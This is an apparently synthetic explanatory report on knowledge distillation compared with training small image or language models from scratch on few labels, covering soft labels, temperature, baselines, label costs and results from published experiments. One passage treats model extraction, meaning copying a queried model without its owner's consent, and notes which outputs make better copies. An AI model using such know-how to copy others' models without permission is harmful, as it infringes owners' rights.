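# Distilling a Copied or Larger Teacher Against Training from Scratch on Few Labels

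## The two training routes and what makes a comparison fair

Knowledge distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller. Engineers mostly use distillation to get a model light enough to run on a phone or a busy server, but it can also help when labelled examples are scarce. Someone with few labels can train a small model on those labels alone, or can train it to imitate a stronger model, which may be their own, a public one, or one they copy without permission. The question is when imitation produces the better small model, and why.

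The example throughout this report is a laboratory that wants its own small image classifier. It has 1,000 photographs that people have labeled with one of ten classes, such as cat, dog or truck, and another 50,000 unlabeled photographs of the same kind. It can also send any picture to a strong classifier and get an answer back. The numbers resemble those of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images that researchers have used in many of the relevant experiments.

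A label is the correct answer attached to an example, here a class name. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Training from scratch starts from random weights and adjusts them on the 1,000 labelled photographs, with no teacher. If a network is pre-trained, somebody has already trained it on other data, often a much larger collection, and the laboratory only has to adapt it.

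Distillation also requires choosing a transfer set, the inputs on which the laboratory collects the teacher's outputs and trains the student. This could be the 1,000 labelled photographs, all 51,000, or pictures from somewhere else. The unsorted photographs are in-domain inputs, drawn from the kind of data the task concerns, while X-rays or scanned maps would be out-of-domain. The amount of data the student gets relative to the teacher also matters. The relative dataset size is the number of examples in the student's training divided by the number in the teacher's, so a teacher trained on 50,000 images and a student trained on 1,000 give a value of 0.02.

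### Soft labels and temperature

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With $z_k$ as the logit of class $k$ and $T$ as the temperature, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k^{T} = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the sum runs over all classes. Ordinary use sets $T$ to 1. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between the logits and spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose there are only three classes, and the teacher's logits for one photograph of a cat are 6, 4 and 0:

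| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 0.879 | 0.547 |
| Dog | 4 | 0.119 | 0.331 |
| Truck | 0 | 0.002 | 0.122 |

The hard label for this picture is just "cat". Each column of probabilities is a soft label. Unlike the hard label, both show that this cat looks much more like a dog than like a truck. The probabilities for dog and truck are too small to influence training much at a temperature of 1, but large enough to have a clear effect at 4.

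The usual distillation loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, adds up two penalties:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,T^2 \sum_k p_k^{T} \log\frac{p_k^{T}}{q_k^{T}} \;-\; \alpha \log q_y$$

Here $p_k^T$ and $q_k^T$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class $k$ at temperature $T$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. In the last term, $y$ is the true class and $q_y$ is the student's probability for it at a temperature of 1. The negative logarithm of $q_y$ is the cross-entropy on the true label. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and the student learns only from the labels when it is 1 and only from the teacher when it is 0. The loss is averaged over the transfer set, and for the 50,000 unsorted photographs it includes only the teacher's term.

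Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, write the loss this way apart from the factor $T^2$, which comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The factor compensates for a high temperature weakening the teacher's effect on the student. If an untrained student gives each of the three classes a probability of one third, then before weighting, the true label pushes the cat logit up by 0.67 and the dog and truck logits down by 0.33 each. At $T = 4$, the teacher's term pushes cat up by 0.85 and truck down by 0.85, and leaves dog almost unchanged. Without the factor, the teacher's pushes would be sixteen times weaker and much smaller than the true label's.

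In 2006, before the method was called distillation, Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil used a large ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, to score extra inputs. They then trained a small neural network on the scores. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, recall that the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. The extra inputs were synthetic, according to Menghani (2021), in *Efficient Deep Learning*. The small network therefore had both a better source of answers and more inputs to learn from, and its success alone doesn't show how much each one helped.

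### What access to the teacher allows

The least a service can return is a hard label. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish four more informative outputs: the top class with its score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. The probabilities of all classes, given to enough decimal places, are nearly as useful as the logits, because raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the soft label at any temperature $T$. The only information lost is a constant added to every logit. Ba and Caruana point out, for example, that logits of 10, 20 and 30 give the same probabilities as logits of −10, 0 and 10.

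More detailed teacher outputs generally produce a better student. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and report that every paper comparing probabilities with hard labels got a better student from probabilities.

A laboratory that has the teacher's weights can run the teacher as often as it likes, read its internal activity as well as its outputs, start the student from some of the teacher's layers, or skip the student and adapt the teacher directly. These options draw on what the teacher learned in training, which is more than any list of answers to 1,000 photographs could provide.

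Distilling a model that one can only query, without its owner's consent, is called model extraction or model stealing. The best-known instance is the large-scale copying of commercial language models. The lack of consent changes the legal position, and it usually comes with poorer access, with no weights, no original training data, and queries that are billed or capped. The only legal point Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) make in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* is that models currently count as trade secrets, so an owner whose model leaks can no longer protect it by legal means. That is surely too simple to hold for every country and contract.

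The student trains on the same data whether the laboratory built the classifier, downloaded it or is querying it against the owner's wishes, provided the classifier returns the same probabilities for the same photographs. Experiments on extraction are therefore evidence about distillation in general, as long as one accounts for the access to the classifier that they assume.

They do often measure something else, though. Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the student is right. Fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the teacher, mistakes included. For $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, a student $s$ and a teacher $t$,

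$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s(x_i)=y_i], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s(x_i)=t(x_i)]$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 if it is false. A student that agrees with a 95%-accurate teacher on 90% of the test could be anywhere from 85% to 95% accurate. Perfect fidelity would fix it at 95%, with all of the teacher's errors. Perfect fidelity is also out of reach by ordinary training. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier with the same random starting weights and the same order of examples as the original, and the copies still agreed with it on only 93.7% of test images. Someone who wants a good small classifier should care about accuracy, and fidelity matters only as a possible explanation of it.

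### Four rivals

"Distillation beats training from scratch" is a claim about a rival, and in the running case there are at least four candidates:

- the same 1,000 labels and nothing else;
- the same 1,000 labels plus the 50,000 unsorted photographs, with no outside teacher;
- the same 1,000 labels on a small network that somebody has pre-trained;
- the same 1,000 labels plus as many new human labels as the cost of the teacher's answers would have bought.

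Papers tend to report that distillation beats training on labels alone, which is the easiest comparison to win. A student distilled on all 51,000 photographs has had fifty-one times as many inputs as the labels-only baseline. It may also have started from pre-trained weights, and someone may have paid for the teacher queries. Any of these advantages could explain the win. Each of the other baselines gets one of them without the teacher, so the student's lead over those baselines can be smaller, or the student can do worse.

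The CIFAR-10 experiments of Jagielski and colleagues show how much unlabelled images can improve accuracy. They trained networks on images labelled by a teacher with 95.75% accuracy. With 1,000 of these images, the networks reached 73.47%. Accuracy rose to 90.63% when they added the remaining training images without labels, using MixMatch. This is a method of semi-supervised learning (learning from a few labelled and many unlabelled examples) in which the network trains partly on its own predictions. Even 250 labelled images with MixMatch gave higher accuracy (87.98%) than 4,000 without it (86.51%). The teacher was so rarely wrong that human labels should work about as well. A distilled student with 85% accuracy would therefore score over eleven points higher than a network trained on 1,000 labelled images alone, but over five points lower than one trained on the same labels with MixMatch.

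Pre-training can also raise accuracy. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber trained a ResNet-34 on the full CIFAR-10 training set and got 93.61% accuracy from random weights and 97.14% from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The gap is probably wider when labels are scarce. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested two large pre-trained image models, CLIP and DINOv2, with a few labels per class in most tasks. Adapting these models on the labelled images alone often matched semi-supervised methods that also used the unlabelled ones. The strongest competing method therefore depends on the starting weights. Unlabelled images help a great deal when training starts from random weights but, on this evidence, often add little to good pre-trained ones. These models are much bigger than a typical student,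 though, and a small pre-trained network may not behave the same way.

It would help if papers reported whether their students started from random or pre-trained weights. Of 47 papers on copying image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 29 do not. Nine of the others trained students from scratch, seven used pre-trained weights and two tried both. Different starting weights can confound a comparison even when a paper reports them. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the small SimpleNet students start from random weights and the ResNet students from pre-trained ones, so any difference between the two designs is partly due to the starting weights.

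A fair comparison also has to include money. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) calculate the cost of a dataset as the number of examples times the price of collecting and labelling each one. At 4 cents per label, the price they take from Amazon's labelling service, having people label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,400. An extraction method that needs 20 million queries would then save money only if each query cost less than about a hundredth of a cent, while one that needs 3,000 in-domain queries would break even at 80 cents per query.

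If the strong classifier costs a tenth of a cent per picture, labelling the laboratory's 50,000 unsorted photographs costs 50 dollars. The same money would buy 1,250 human labels, so a fair comparison gives the model trained from scratch 2,250 labels instead of 1,000. With medical images, expert labels are expensive, so the same money buys fewer of them and the comparison favours the teacher far more.

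Shafran and colleagues argue that with in-domain inputs the teacher is only a source of labels. Their students did almost equally well when trained on the teacher's probabilities, its hard labels or the true labels. This seems to conflict with the papers that found probabilities better, but if it holds for a given task, the choice between the teacher's labels and true labels depends on the price per label.

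A fair comparison also has to use the same training recipe for both routes. Shafran and colleagues' students reached 79.21% on CIFAR-10 with about 5,000 teacher-labelled images, while Jagielski and colleagues' reached 86.51% with 4,000, from a teacher of nearly the same accuracy. The seven-point difference presumably comes from the networks and training settings. Because it is larger than many of the gains that people credit to distillation, comparing one paper's student with another paper's baseline is nearly meaningless.

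Labels used for tuning also count, though they are easier to overlook. A laboratory that trains on 1,000 labelled photographs and picks its training settings with 5,000 more has used 6,000 labels, even if it reports only 1,000. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by ranking settings on seven measures that need no labels. Lanzillotta and colleagues compare pairs of students with the same design, inputs and settings, one trained on the teacher's outputs and the other on true labels. In their tests with pre-trained teachers, they tuned the settings for the label-trained student and used the same ones for the distilled student, which if anything favours the label-trained student.

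## What a teacher's probabilities add when the inputs are the same

Suppose the laboratory sets aside its 50,000 unlabelled photographs and sends only the 1,000 labelled ones to the strong classifier. It then trains two identical small networks on those 1,000 photographs, one with the human labels as targets and the other with the classifier's probabilities. Because the inputs are the same, any difference in accuracy comes from the training targets or from chance.

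### Variance and bias

Some photographs are ambiguous. Imagine that 70% of all pictures with a certain kind of blur show a cat and 30% show a dog. The ideal answer for such a picture is a probability of 0.7 for "cat", but a human label is always either "cat" or "dog". A student that trains on labels can only recover the 0.7 by averaging over many similar pictures. The average of $n$ labels is correct in the long run, but it varies from one sample to the next, with a variance of

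$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n} = \frac{0.21}{n}$$

Now suppose that the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.6. Its squared error is 0.01, and more pictures won't reduce it. With five labels, the expected squared error of the average is 0.042, about four times the teacher's. With 100 labels it is 0.0021, about a fifth of the teacher's. The two errors are equal at 21 labels, and with fewer labels than that the teacher's is lower. If the teacher were slightly better and gave 0.65, the errors would not be equal until there were 84 labels.

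The laboratory can also combine the teacher's probability with the labels. With 21 labels, the midpoint between the teacher's 0.6 and the average label has an expected squared error of 0.005, half that of either estimate alone. This is a good reason to keep both the teacher's answers and the true labels in the distillation loss. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results when they weighted the true labels considerably less than the teacher's answers.

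In $n = 21$, $n$ is closer to the number of labelled photographs that the network treats as alike than to the size of the dataset. A laboratory seldom has 21 labels for one kind of blurry picture.

The general version of this argument comes from Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*. Let $R(f)$ be the average loss of a student $f$ on new data, and $\tilde R(f)$ its average loss on $N$ transfer inputs when the teacher's probabilities $p_t$ replace the labels. If $p^*$ stands for the true class probabilities and $\ell(f(x))$ for the list of losses that the student would incur under each possible label, then

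$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde R(f)-R(f))^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{V}\left[p_t(x)^{\top}\ell(f(x))\right] + C\left(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_t(x)-p^*(x)\rVert\right)^2$$

where $\mathbb{V}$ is a variance and $C$ a constant. The left side measures how badly the training loss can mislead the student. The first term on the right shrinks as the transfer set grows, but the second depends only on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones. The result assumes that the loss has an upper limit and that teacher and student train on separate samples. It is also only an upper bound, so a teacher with poor probabilities might still do better than it suggests.

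To test the argument, Menon and colleagues invented a two-class problem whose true probabilities they could calculate. With few examples, students trained on those probabilities were clearly more accurate than students trained on labels, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew from 5 towards 500. In another test, they distorted the probabilities without changing which class had the highest one. The resulting teachers were all equally accurate, but the students got worse as the probabilities became more distorted.

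With ordinary networks too, the most accurate teacher may not produce the best student. Menon and colleagues distilled teachers of 8 to 56 layers into an 8-layer student on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but the best student came from the 14-layer teacher, whose probabilities fitted the test labels best. If the laboratory has a choice of teachers, it should compare how well their probabilities fit held-out labels, as well as their accuracy.

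This argument doesn't explain why soft labels often help a great deal in experiments with clear photographs. Most clear photographs have only one right class, so the true probabilities are 1 and 0. The human labels already match these exactly, which leaves no variance for a teacher to remove.

### What a soft label reveals about the teacher

A soft label also measures the function that the teacher computes. In the simplest case, the teacher multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results to get a logit, and answers "yes" if the logit is at least zero. Suppose there are two weights, 2 and −1, and the student has to find them. For the input (1, 0), the logit is 2 and the teacher's probability of "yes" is 0.881. For (1, 1), the logit is 1 and the probability is 0.731. The student can convert these probabilities back to logits, which gives two equations with only one solution for the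 two weights. Hard labels would show only that both answers are "yes", which is true for infinitely many pairs of weights.

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved that ordinary training finds this solution when the teacher and student are both linear classifiers with two classes and $d$ input numbers. The student's weights start at or near zero, and it trains to convergence in steps so small that the weights effectively move continuously. It recovers the teacher's weights exactly if it has at least $d$ examples, and otherwise gets the closest approximation it can build from its inputs.

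They also bounded the student's disagreement with the teacher when there are fewer than $d$ examples. If no inputs lie near the boundary between the classes, the student matches the teacher on every test input as long as one training input points in nearly the same direction as the teacher's weights. If $\gamma$ is the chance that a random input doesn't align well enough, the expected disagreement is at most $\gamma^n$, the chance that all $n$ training inputs fail to align. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 12% after 20 examples and 0.5% after 50. Adding an example never turns the student's weights further from the teacher's, though it can when training on hard labels.

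These results concern fidelity to the teacher rather than accuracy, and the laboratory's case is very different from the one they cover. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so 1,000 photographs would not determine even a linear teacher, and a typical image network is nonlinear and has millions of weights. According to Lanzillotta and colleagues, later work extended the analysis to extremely wide networks, but only by assuming that training leaves the network's internal features fixed. Still, the theorem shows how soft labels can help even when no picture is ambiguous.

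An early experiment by Hinton and colleagues suggests that real networks use this information too. They trained a large network on 60,000 handwritten digits, using strong regularization (measures that stop a network from memorizing its examples) and shifting the images by up to two pixels. It made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on the labels without regularization, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. The smaller network never saw a shifted image, so the benefit of the shifts must have reached it through the probabilities. However, the comparison makes distillation look better than it is, because the laboratory could shift its own images and regularize its own network without a teacher.

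Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of the errors occurred because the constant that the network adds to the logit for "3" was far too low. After they raised it, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose the correction using the test set, so this figure is somewhat optimistic. Still, the student could only have learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when it saw other digits.

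### How large the gain is

Hinton and colleagues also trained a speech recognizer with soft labels on 3% of the data and found that the soft labels reduced overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. A decade later, in October 2025, Lanzillotta and colleagues published the first systematic measurements across dataset sizes in modern networks.

They trained a teacher on labels, then trained their matched pairs of students on various fractions of the data, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. For CIFAR-10 they used about six million synthetic images that another model had generated in the style of the originals, and trained the teacher on 60,000 of them. For CIFAR-100 they used the real images, with an 11.5-million-parameter ResNet-18 as both teacher and student. The table gives the label-trained student's accuracy in percent and the percentage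 points that distillation added.

| Relative dataset size | CIFAR-100, labels | Added by distillation | CIFAR-10, labels | Added by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12.4 | +9.8 | 56.9 | +4.7 |
| 0.1 | 35.4 | +25.5 | 74.2 | +6.0 |
| 0.2 | 53.2 | +16.7 | 78.8 | +4.8 |
| 0.4 | 65.7 | +8.8 | 82.4 | +3.3 |
| 1.0 | 74.4 | +2.1 | 85.4 | +1.5 |

On CIFAR-100, the gain from the teacher's probabilities is twelve times as large with a tenth of the data as with all of it, but it doesn't keep growing as data gets scarcer. With 2% of the data, or around ten pictures per class, the distilled student is only 22% accurate. The gain on CIFAR-10 is much smaller throughout. One likely reason is that a soft label contains 99 independent numbers when there are 100 classes but only nine when there are ten, while a hard label is a single class name in both cases.

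The table also shows how many labels the teacher's answers save. On CIFAR-100 at a relative size of 0.1, the distilled student reaches 60.8%, and the label-trained student would need about three times as many images to match it. In the row closest to the laboratory's situation, CIFAR-10 at 0.02 (1,200 images), the distilled student reaches 61.7%. By linear interpolation, the label-trained student would need at most twice as many images to match that. The extra 1,300 labels would cost about $52 at 4 cents each, while the teacher's answers would cost $1.20 at a tenth of a cent each.

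Still, the 4.7-point gain is small compared with the 17 points that Jagielski and colleagues gained from unlabelled images with MixMatch, although the experiments differ. Lanzillotta and colleagues didn't optimize their CIFAR-10 settings, and 85.4% accuracy with all the data is weak for that task. They used established settings for CIFAR-100, which makes the gains there more convincing.

They found the same pattern in larger image collections and in text. The gain peaked at about 15 points on ImageNet and about 10% on Languini Books, a collection of books on which they trained small language models. But when they counted the computation used to run the teacher as well as to train a 27-million-parameter language model, distillation used computation less efficiently than training on the text alone in two of three configurations. This count excludes the computation used to train the teacher.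 A laboratory with few labels and plenty of computing time can ignore the extra computation, though it probably matters to a laboratory with plenty of text.

### Which part of the soft label helps

Softening the labels is unlikely to explain these gains by itself. Label smoothing does this without a teacher, by taking a little probability away from the true class and dividing it equally among the others. It discourages overconfidence but contains no information about which classes resemble each other. Lanzillotta and colleagues tried it at every dataset size. It added 0.4 to 0.6 points on CIFAR-100, and its effect on CIFAR-10 ranged from −0.8 to +0.3 points. They used only one smoothing strength, with three temperatures, and a better choice might have added a little more, but hardly 25 points.

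In another test they kept the teacher but reduced its answers to hard labels. This consistently shrank the gain, especially when there was little data. So the teacher's choice of class is not the main source of the benefit when the student already has true labels for the same pictures. Shafran and colleagues saw almost no such effect, so its size depends on the set-up.

Higher temperatures helped as well, especially with little data. For a temperature that is high compared with the logits, Hinton and colleagues derived a simple formula for how the distillation loss changes with the student's logit $z_k$. If $v_k$ is the teacher's logit, there are $K$ classes and both sets of logits average zero, then before the $T^2$ factor

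$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} \approx \frac{1}{K\,T^2}\,(z_k - v_k)$$

Training therefore moves each of the student's logits towards the teacher's, including those of very unlikely classes. For the cat photograph, the teacher's logits for cat, dog and truck were 6, 4 and 0, or 2.67, 0.67 and −3.33 after subtracting their average. At a high temperature, training corrects a one-unit error in the truck logit as strongly as a one-unit error in the cat logit. This is close to the setting of Phuong and Lampert's theorem, where each example gives an equation about the teacher.

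The best temperature varies, however. When Menon and colleagues distilled a 32-layer network into a 14-layer one on CIFAR-100, the teacher's probabilities were most accurate at a temperature of 2, but the student did best at 3 and got worse at higher temperatures. Their formula softens only the teacher's answers, while Hinton and Lanzillotta soften the student's too, which may account for some of the difference. The best temperature also depends on the student's size. In the digit experiments, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer, but students with 30 units did best between 2.5 and 4. A network that small can't reproduce all of the teacher's logits, so it probably does better by concentrating on the likely classes.

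Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that the more distillation raised a student's agreement with the teacher on test images (its fidelity), the more it raised accuracy, although agreement never reached 100%. This correlation is weak evidence that greater agreement caused the accuracy gain. The teacher was usually more accurate than the students, so anything that makes a student more accurate will tend to make it agree with the teacher more often. On the training images, higher temperatures lowered agreement while improving test accuracy.

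Lanzillotta and colleagues compared which pairs of pictures teacher and student represented as similar in the layer just before the logits. Distilled image students resembled the teacher much more than label-trained ones did, particularly with little data, even though they had trained only on its outputs. After the researchers refitted the last layer of both students on the full labelled dataset, the distilled student still outperformed the label-trained one, so distillation must have improved the earlier layers too. In the language models, though, distilled students often resembled the teacher less than label-trained ones did, so the gain there may have a different cause.

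### When labels overtake the teacher

A fixed teacher makes the same errors however many inputs the student sees, while a student trained on true labels keeps improving as it gets more of them. The label-trained student must therefore catch up with the distilled one at some dataset size, as it did at 21 in the blurry-cat example. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that this happened at a relative dataset size of about 1 when the teacher and student had the same design. When the students had more data than the teacher, the distilled ones levelled off slightly above the teacher's accuracy and the label-trained ones passed them.

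The crossover came earlier when the student was larger than the teacher. On CIFAR-10, a student with 77 times as many parameters as its teacher did better with labels once the relative size reached about 0.7. On Languini Books, where the student was only four times as large as its teacher, the crossover came at about 0.083. Lanzillotta and colleagues propose that the crossover is inversely proportional to the ratio of student size to teacher size.

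These two points do not establish that rule. They come from different datasets and different kinds of network, and the larger ratio goes with the later crossover, the opposite of what the rule predicts. The rule also fails when fitted to each dataset separately. If the crossover is at 1 for equal sizes, the rule puts it at about 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on the books, both far from the measured values. The experiments do support a weaker claim, that within a dataset a larger student reaches the crossover sooner. Measuring how much sooner would require testing many more combinations of sizes, as researchers have done to fit distillation scaling laws.

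The teacher's quality can also move the crossover. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained vision transformers, a type of network that learns poorly from small image collections. A vision transformer teacher reached only 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 teacher produced a larger gain, which persisted beyond a relative size of 1. They suspect that the ResNet's much lower error rate explains the difference.

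### Teachers that start from other data

So far the teacher has learned the same task from more labels. More often, a laboratory will adapt a public pre-trained network. Lanzillotta and colleagues took a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large image collection, and retrained only its last layer on each of six smaller datasets. They then trained pairs of students on the same images, with these accuracies in percent:

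| Dataset | Training images | Labels | Distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 1,020 | 35.8 | 41.4 | 86.6 |
| Textures | 1,880 | 28.4 | 37.0 | 67.4 |
| Aircraft | 6,667 | 53.4 | 54.7 | 45.2 |
| Caltech objects | 7,810 | 71.6 | 74.0 | 94.0 |
| Cars | 8,144 | 70.2 | 73.8 | 55.0 |
| Food | 75,750 | 81.8 | 75.1 | 70.8 |

Distillation wins on five of the six, and Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that it can be highly beneficial when data is very limited. The flower results are less encouraging, because the student gains 5.5 points from the teacher but remains 45 points behind it. The teacher learned to recognize these flowers from the same 1,020 labels, so its advantage comes from pre-training, and the student picks up only a small part of that advantage from the teacher's answers on 1,020 images. A laboratory that can run the pre-trained network should use it. One that needs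 a smaller network should look for a small pre-trained one before accepting the student's 41%.

On aircraft and cars, the distilled student beats the label-trained one even though the teacher is less accurate than either. The 1.3-point difference on aircraft is well within the variation between runs, but the 3.6-point difference on cars is harder to attribute to that variation. A teacher that is wrong more often than the student can still help, because an estimate of 0.6 is useful when the true probability is 0.7 and labels are few. This teacher's last layer was also trained on the same images it then labelled for the student, so its predictions on those images were probably better than its accuracy on new images suggests.

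On food the teacher is again weaker than the label-trained student, by 11 points, and this time distillation makes the student almost 7 points worse. The teacher was even further behind on cars, so its weakness can't be the whole explanation. The cars dataset has about 42 training images per class, and the food dataset has 750. With 750 labels per class, the student has little variance left for distillation to remove, so the harm from the teacher's errors outweighs the benefit of its probabilities.

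### When the teacher has no extra data

In self-distillation, a network trains on labels and then serves as the teacher for a new network of the same design on the same data. This often helps, which is surprising because the teacher has seen no example that the student lacks. Lanzillotta and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Furlanello and colleagues in which self-distillation added 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' own experiments with the full datasets, the gains were somewhat larger, at 1.5 and 2.1 points. These are all far smaller than the 25 points gained from a teacher with ten times the student's data, so most of that larger gain must come from the labels that only the teacher had.

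The variance argument requires separate samples for teacher and student, so it doesn't directly cover this case. Menon and colleagues acknowledged this in *Why distillation helps* (2020), an earlier version of their paper. They point to other work showing that, for a simpler class of models, self-distillation has the same effect as stronger regularization. Another theory, from Allen-Zhu and Li, compares self-distillation to an ensemble. Pictures of a class often have several features that identify it, and a network tends to learn only some of them. A second network with different random starting weights learns others, and if it also has to match the first, it learns more of them than either would alone.

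A real ensemble makes a better teacher. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech networks on the same 2,000 hours of recordings, each from different random starting weights. A single network classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, and the average of all ten classified 61.1%. A single student trained on the same recordings with the ensemble's soft labels reached 60.8%, which is 86% of the improvement, and took a tenth of the computation to run. The word error rate of the final transcripts improved less, from 10.9% to 10.7% for both the ensemble and the student.

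The same approach works for language models when text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training data to 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text but set no limit on computation. They measured the models' loss on new text. Loss is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

| Model, trained on the same 200 million tokens | Loss |
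|---|---|
| Best single model with standard settings | 3.75 |
| 300 million parameters, tuned regularization | 3.57 |
| The same size, self-distilled | about 3.43 |
| The same size, distilled from eight models | 3.36 |
| The eight models together | 3.32 |

The distilled student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Its loss was also lower than the 3.43 that Kim and colleagues estimate for a single, infinitely large regularized model. A reduction from 3.57 to 3.36 means the model gives the correct next token about 23% more probability on average (geometric mean). On three standard question-answering tests, the best distilled model beat an unregularized one of the same size by about 7%, although some of that gain comes from regularization.

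The two routes didn't use quite the same inputs in this experiment. The teachers generated new text, and the students trained on a mixture of this and the original 200 million tokens. The gain could therefore come from the extra text as well as the teachers' word probabilities. But the students used no additional human text, and Kim and colleagues credit the mixture with preventing the decline in quality that others have seen in models trained on their own output.

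The measured benefit of distillation in this experiment also depends on the baseline. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed over 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Tuning regularization alone lowered the loss from 3.75 to 3.57. Distillation lowered the loss by 0.39 compared with the standard settings, but tuning achieved almost half of that reduction without a teacher. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, confirmed the value of weight decay in hundreds of models trained on text repeated up to 16 times. Using ten times the usual weight decay cut their measure of overfitting by about 70%.

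Self-distillation seems to add nothing once an ensemble is large. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Kim and colleagues, combined growing numbers of self-distilled models into ensembles. Small ensembles of these models did better than ensembles of the same number of ordinary models, but the estimated limit for very large ensembles was 3.32, against 3.31 for ordinary models. This is what one would expect if self-distillation is a way to get part of the benefit of an ensemble with less compute.

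*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) uses soft labels on identical text, which avoids the problem of generated inputs. A 1.8-billion-parameter model makes many passes over 100 million tokens, and a copy is saved every two passes. After a warm-up period, each new copy trains on both the text and the previous copy's soft labels. An ensemble of the copies reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight independent models after the same total number of passes. The method also changes the training schedule and the weighting of the copies, so we can't attribute the whole difference to distillation.

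How well a student does against its teachers' ensemble can depend on the amount of training text. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), a 58-million-parameter student learned from two teachers that had trained on the same encyclopedia text as the student. On Entity Tracking, which tests whether a model can follow changes to the objects in a story, the student scored 37.1 with 10 million words, and one pair of teachers together scored 25.2. With 37 million words, the student scored about 22 and the teachers between 24 and 27. The student's score oddly fell by about 15 points with nearly four times as much text, and a single test this erratic is not a good basis for choosing between a student and its teachers.

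## Letting the teacher label more inputs from the same domain

The laboratory still has its 50,000 unlabelled photographs, and a strong classifier can turn them into training examples in three steps:

1. Set aside some of the 1,000 human-labelled photographs for choosing settings and checking the result.
2. Send every unlabelled photograph to the classifier and store the probabilities that come back.
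3. Train the small network on these photographs with the distillation loss, together with the remaining human-labelled ones.

Without step 1, the laboratory could measure only how often the student agrees with the classifier, and not how often either is right.

The extra photographs can help more than soft labels do, because a soft label describes the teacher's behaviour on only one picture. If none of the 1,000 photographs shows a white cat in snow, the student has to extrapolate from other pictures to match the teacher on one. Similarly, the first term of the bound from Menon and colleagues is a variance divided by the number of transfer inputs. Soft labels reduce the part of that variance that comes from label noise, but only more photographs can average out the part that comes from differences between photographs. Going from 1,000 to 51,000 inputs divides the term by 51.

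### A teacher trained on a billion images

Jagielski and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet. Their teacher, trained on a billion Instagram images, had a top-5 accuracy of 97.2%, meaning that the right class was among its five most probable for 97.2% of test images. They treated ImageNet's 1.3 million training images as unlabelled, collected the teacher's probabilities for 10% or all of them, and trained 50-layer and 200-layer networks on those probabilities. They also trained the same networks on the true labels. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent.

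| Network | Share of ImageNet | True labels | Teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50 | 10% | 81.86 | 82.71 |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 10% | 83.50 | 84.81 |
| ResNet-v2-50 | 100% | 92.45 | 93.00 |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 100% | 93.70 | 94.26 |

For the 50-layer network trained on 10% of the images, replacing the true labels with the teacher's adds 0.85 points, while using true labels for all the images adds 10.59. Someone with true labels for only a tenth of the images could go from 81.86% to 93.00% by training on the teacher's labels for all of them. About 10.3 of those 11.1 points come from the additional images.

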